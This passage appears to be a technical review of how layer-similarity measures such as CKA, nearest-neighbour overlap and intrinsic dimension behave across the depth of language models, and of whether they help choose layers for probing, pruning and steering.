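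Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers in 13 language models. They used 512 web texts with a sequence length of 128 tokens and averaged each text's hidden states across tokens. The maps they present have a large block of similar middle layers between an early and a late phase. *CAST* (2025) describes a similar three-part pattern using CKA with an RBF kernel.

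Usama and Jung emphasise that non-adjacent layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 outnumber adjacent ones by 3.6 to 15.9 times. But a 32-layer model has 15 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones, so the shares below, calculated from their counts, are easier to interpret.

| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs with CKA ≥ 0.8 | Non-adjacent pairs with CKA ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 100% | 100% |
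| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 100% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 97% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 91% | 22% |

In Gemma-2-2B, even the first and last layers have a CKA of at least 0.8, so by this standard the whole model is one plateau. Qwen3-8B has far fewer similar pairs of layers, although the inputs and the measure are the same.

The first token probably does not explain the broadest plateaus. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 normally begin every text with the same start token. If all the texts have 128 tokens, this token adds the same vector to every average, and centring removes that vector. Massive activations could still matter if some texts were shorter or if the activations also occurred at other tokens.

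Small samples inflate CKA, so using only 512 texts could exaggerate the plateau, though it is unlikely to produce the plateau by itself. Unrelated layers would reach a CKA of 0.8 only if their variance were spread evenly over about 2,000 directions, far more than most measurements of hidden states suggest. But with 500 effective directions, a CKA that would be 0.6 with unlimited texts rises to about 0.8 with 512. Usama and Jung report that their results are stable down to 64 texts, but this doesn't rule out inflation, because CKA is inflated even more in smaller samples. A larger sample or debiased CKA would be a better test.

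The residual stream also contributes to the plateau. Usama and Jung attribute the similarity to the stream's growth, which makes each layer's output small compared with the stream it is added to. If they are right, we would expect a plateau even when layers keep adding new information.

A few directions with high variance could explain the rest of the disagreement, and they need not be artefacts. Suppose 2,048 texts fall into 16 equally distant topics of 128 texts each. At two layers, the topics account for 60% of the variance and have the same arrangement. The other 40% is spread evenly over 400 directions and arranges the texts within each topic in unrelated ways. CKA between the layers is about 0.98, because each topic direction has far more variance than any of the other 400. But mutual kNN with k = 10 is only 10/127, or 0.08, because only the arrangement of the topics has stabilised.

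This could reconcile the results for Llama-3.1-8B, but the studies also differ in which tokens they compare. An average over 128 tokens mostly reflects which words the text contains, and those words are the same at every layer. The last token's hidden state has to help predict the next word, so it may change much more between layers. Computing both measures on both kinds of vector, with the same texts, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

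The depth at which the plateau begins also varies. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* treats CKA as only one piece of evidence and combines it with four other diagnostics to locate the boundaries of the sustained middle geometry. This geometry begins around layer 34 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, or 43% of the way through, compared with 13% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Another problem with CKA is that some of the apparent agreement between late layers of different models may be due to chance. Shi and colleagues compared three LLaMA-1 models with other models and predicted the chance score for every pair of layers, using only the number of directions in which each layer effectively varies. The predicted chance scores were highest at 80 to 88% of depth, where the measured scores were also highest.

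### Intrinsic dimension gives another set of phases

Valeriani and colleagues also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data approximately without losing information. A sheet of paper rolled up in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2, for example, although it occupies three-dimensional space. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each of N points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

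$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln(r_{i2}/r_{i1})}$$

In high dimensions, the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. If r₂ is 10% larger than r₁ for every point, the estimate is about 10.

In the protein models, the estimate rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there until it rose again near the end. The plateau covered the same layers as the high neighbour overlap. In the image models, the estimate reached a minimum at about 40% of depth, where an image's neighbours also agreed best with its class label. Valeriani and colleagues therefore propose using the minimum to find the layers with the most meaningful representations without labels.

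Llama-2-70B fit the pattern less neatly because its estimate had three peaks and two minima. At the first minimum, neighbours agreed best on whether a sentence was positive or negative, as the proposal predicts, but a researcher without labels would not have known which minimum to choose.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) add a theoretical objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They prove that true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, and they argue that almost all standard architectures meet this condition. The early rise in the estimates therefore can't be a rise in true intrinsic dimension. For language models, the true value is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary gives only a countable set of possible inputs.

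They measured Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B using the last token of each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. In the early layers, distances to nearer and farther neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios between them towards 1 and so raised the estimates. For example, if a layer adds variation unrelated to the existing geometry and this increases every squared distance by 300, distances of 10 and 11 become 20 and 20.5, and the estimate rises from about 10 to about 39.

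The curves closely resembled the entropy of the variance, which is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few account for most of it. Schulte and Rügamer therefore recommend treating the estimates as a sign of how variance is distributed. The estimates can still be useful for choosing layers, as the protein results suggest. But a plateau means only that the distribution of variance has stopped changing, which can happen while the representations of individual texts are still changing.

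In the same experiment, cosine similarity alone would have suggested that the representations were stable. The average cosine similarity between different texts stayed at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia across the layers, while the distances between texts and the lengths of their vectors kept growing.

### Mixing, compressing and refining

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues combine several of these observations into a three-phase account. In the first 20% of layers, attention is spread widely and tokens exchange information. From 20% to 85% of the way through, massive activations dominate the token matrix, its entropy is low, and many attention heads attend mostly to the first token and so contribute little. In the last 15%, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow to lengths closer to the first token's, and attention shifts to specific positions, such as the previous token.

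These boundaries are approximate. The mixing phase ends where the massive activations appear, typically in layers 0 to 5, so it lasts only one layer in some models and about 20% of the depth in others.

We can't infer from the middle phase whether ordinary tokens have stabilised, because a single very long vector can keep the entropy of the token matrix low. Ordinary tokens also begin to grow at around 40 to 60% of depth, well before the proposed third phase. The changes in attention don't depend on the spectrum of the token matrix, so they are better evidence that layers at different depths function differently.

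### When does the prediction settle?

The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to earlier hidden states, shows that predictions keep changing throughout the supposed plateau. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used it on Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last, and in several models it fell most sharply in the final phase. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the larger models stayed nearly flat until 40 to 60% of depth and then rose quickly.

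The logit lens can make a prediction seem to appear later than it does, because an early layer may represent the answer in directions that the output matrix doesn't read. The tuned lens reduces this problem by applying a linear map and an offset, fitted for each layer, before the output matrix. But the fitted map may also perform some computation that the model itself does only in later layers.

Linear classifiers trained on each layer can give very different results from the logit lens. On ARC Easy, a set of science questions, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that classifier accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of depth and then declined, while logit lens accuracy was still rising. The middle layers already contained information about the answer, but not yet in the form that the output matrix needs.

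The choice of layer may matter little for classifiers after a certain depth. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested classifiers at ten depths in each of three models, on tasks such as detecting truthfulness and sentiment. It scored them by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. From three-eighths of the depth onwards, each model's score on each task varied by at most 0.04. The best layers averaged about 0.96, so the scores may have levelled off partly because the tasks were too easy to show differences between layers.

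According to a summary by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues argue that later layers mainly refine probabilities rather than compose new computations. Refinement can still matter because it can lower perplexity without changing the predicted token. If the correct token is already ranked first and its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, perplexity for that token falls from 10 to 2. A definition of stability based on the top-ranked token would not capture this improvement.

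### Why geometry and predictions can change separately

Suppose a model is choosing between "yes" and "no", and its hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and a length of 64 after normalisation. The output vectors for the two words differ by a vector of length 2, and a layer changes the hidden state's component in that direction from −1 to 1. The difference between the two scores goes from −2 to 2, so the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 88%, but the cosine between the old and new hidden states is 0.9995. If the texts vary equally in all directions and the layer randomly shuffles only this component's values among them, CKA is 0.9998.

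Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours can also change a lot while the ranking of the output tokens stays the same. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 64 at right angles to the hidden state, in a direction that the output matrix maps almost to zero. The cosine falls to 0.71, and many nearest neighbours can change if the added vector differs from text to text. Normalisation then shrinks the original part of the vector by 29%, which reduces the differences between the token scores by the same proportion. This makes the output probabilities more even but leaves the tokens in the same order.

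Real models can also undo a change before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model by adding a classifier's direction to the hidden states at one layer. Classifiers detected the effect at that layer, but it disappeared within a few layers, and the model's behaviour didn't change. When the paper steered over a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

The table puts the main depth claims side by side, with an artefact that could produce the same result in each case.

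| Measure | Models and data | Apparent point of stability | What could mimic it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-token cosine, neighbouring layers | Most language models, individual tokens | Late layers | Growth of the residual stream |
| Mutual kNN, neighbouring layers | Protein models, average over all positions (Valeriani and colleagues) | From 40% of depth until the final layers | Sequence length or another property that stays the same at every layer |
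| Mutual kNN across models | 24 language models, web texts, last token (Wolfram and Schein) | Only in late layers, if at all | Shared endings of texts, or a rogue dimension |
| CKA | 13 language models, web texts, average over all tokens (Usama and Jung) | Varies from a middle block to the whole model | High-variance directions, or too few texts |
| Estimated intrinsic dimension | Protein models, average over all positions (Valeriani and colleagues) | After the first third, until near the end | An unchanged spread of variance while individual inputs move |
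| Entropy of the token matrix | Six language models, maths problems, all tokens (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | 20 to 85% of depth | A massive activation in the first token |
| Logit lens | Several language models, Wikipedia text (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | None before the last layer | Earlier layers that use directions the output matrix doesn't read |
| Linear classifiers | Three language models, labelled statements and questions (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*) | From three-eighths of depth | Tasks on which most layers are near the maximum score |

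### Is similarity a good guide to choosing a layer?

No one appears to have published a study that chooses layers by their similarity to one another and then checks the choice by training a classifier or steering the model at every layer. The closest experiments test other uses of layers.

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) compared the token distributions from every layer of Qwen3-8B. They then removed or repeated every block of consecutive layers and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Both approaches showed boundaries at layers 6 and 25 of 36. Removing or repeating blocks that crossed layer 6 destroyed accuracy, while removing layers after 25 had little effect. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues call the result correlational, and it covers one model and one benchmark.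 The similarity comparison used predictions, so it doesn't show that CKA or cosine similarity would have found the same boundaries.

Usama and Jung tested whether similar layers can replace one another. They divided each model's layers into groups of similar ones, kept one layer from each group and fine-tuned the resulting model, which had half as many layers. The table gives perplexities for two models whose layers they grouped by cosine similarity. Block Influence is 1 minus the cosine between a layer's input and output.

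| How they chose the layers to keep | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All layers kept | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest Block Influence, no groups | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| Highest Block Influence in each group | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Most similar to the rest of its group | 449.9 | 35.0 |

Grouping helped, so the similarity map contained useful information. But the layers within a group were not interchangeable in Llama-3.1-8B, where keeping the most typical layer instead of the one with the highest Block Influence made perplexity almost 13 times higher, even after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, grouping by CKA worked worse than grouping by cosine. Keeping the most typical layer gave a perplexity of 48.9 with CKA and 35.0 with cosine.

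The result can also depend on whether the similarity map uses averaged or individual tokens. For Mistral-7B, grouping was 13.4% worse than Block Influence alone when Usama and Jung averaged over tokens before comparing layers. The gap narrowed to 5.3% when they computed CKA from all the individual tokens.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for using CKA to find important layers. In all the cases it shows, substituting layers with a lower average CKA tended to change the loss more. The CKA pattern was also very similar across datasets for a given model. This consistency is useful if some layers matter for every task, but it makes CKA a poor way to find the best layer for a particular concept, because using it would select much the same layer for every concept.

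The best layer for steering can differ between concepts. In Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that classifiers performed about equally well from layer 13 to layer 23, but steering tests gave the strongest results at layer 17 for sentiment and layer 23 for topic. A measure that plateaus across these layers can't show which one is best for steering a given concept.

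The layer where a classifier works best may not be the best place to intervene. In MDLM, a smaller diffusion model, classifier accuracy peaked at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, which has the same architecture but a different training objective, steering worked far better at layers 8 to 10 than at layers 5 to 7. The paper suggests that the training objective causes the difference.

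*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects layers separately for detecting a behaviour and for steering it. For detection, it chooses the one layer where detection works best. For steering, it tries every layer and chooses the five consecutive ones with the largest combined effect, because the effect is spread across neighbouring layers.

Trying every layer takes many runs, but labelled examples can narrow the search. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by d′, a measure of how far apart two groups of examples lie relative to their spread. Steering at the highest-ranked layer took 5 runs and achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three took 15 runs and achieved 97%, compared with 110 runs for the full search. The method worked least well for hallucination in all three models tested.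 Unlike a similarity score between layers, d′ is specific to the concept that the researcher wants to change, so it can rank the layers differently for different concepts.
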